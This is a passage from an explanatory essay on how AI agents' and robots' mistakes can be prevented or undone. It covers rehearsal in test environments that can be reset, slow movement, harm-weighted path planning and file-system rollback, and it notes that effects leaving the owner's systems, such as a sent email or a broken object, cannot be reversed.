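Robots can't use most of these remedies, but their designers can make errors rarer and less harmful, for example through rehearsal. *HarnessPAI* describes robots that run a fixed program, which a coding agent revises between attempts in test environments that researchers can reset. The program also checks each step before starting the next, such as confirming that an arm is holding an object before moving it. This method succeeded 96.5% of the time on a benchmark that rearranges familiar scenes. The paper warns that a robot in real use can't rely on a reset.

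Rehearsing a robot's movement in simulation is a little like staging a file, since both let people find an error before it takes effect. But when a user commits a staged file, the computer writes exactly what the user reviewed, while a rehearsed movement only predicts the real one. For example, the real cup may be heavier or more slippery than the simulated one.

Robots can also move slowly, which softens any collision and gives people more time to step aside, but the work takes longer.

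Choosing a slightly longer, safer path may prevent most of the damage. In simulated drops by Nguyen and colleagues, taking a path 6% longer than the shortest one cut the average harm score from 5.6 to 0.4.

Even so, the robot would have picked the shortest path. Its planner adds a path's length to its predicted harm, and the shortest path had the lower total, 1.280 + 0.430 = 1.710 against 1.359 + 0.363 = 1.722. The planner would choose the detour only if it multiplied the predicted harm by about 1.2 or more. Somebody has to set that multiplier by deciding how much extra movement is worth making to protect a laptop.

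None of these methods restores a broken object. A family can prevent some irreversible physical losses by buying plastic cups or keeping a spare, but they can't replace a child who is in the kitchen.

### In principle and in today's products

In principle, the reply is right about data that the owner controls. Engineers can make nearly every edit and deletion in their own files and databases reversible, often with little delay. YoloFS needed only 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files in a test on the Linux operating system's code. No robot can restore a shattered vase in a similar way. The reply is much weaker once an effect leaves the owner's systems. Better design can hold back a medical record before an agent sends it, but can't retrieve it afterwards, and a rollback can't repair a reactor that software has overheated.

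The difference is smaller in the products people use now. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, found that the evidence for rollback and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Only one study covered agent applications in real use. Hapuarachchi found no product that offered compensating actions for effects in outside systems. Coding agents are the main exception, because programmers already keep their work under version control and review changes before releasing them. A company could hold an agent's emails as drafts, but if it connects the agent directly to its email account, the messages go out at once, including any that send a client's file to the wrong person.
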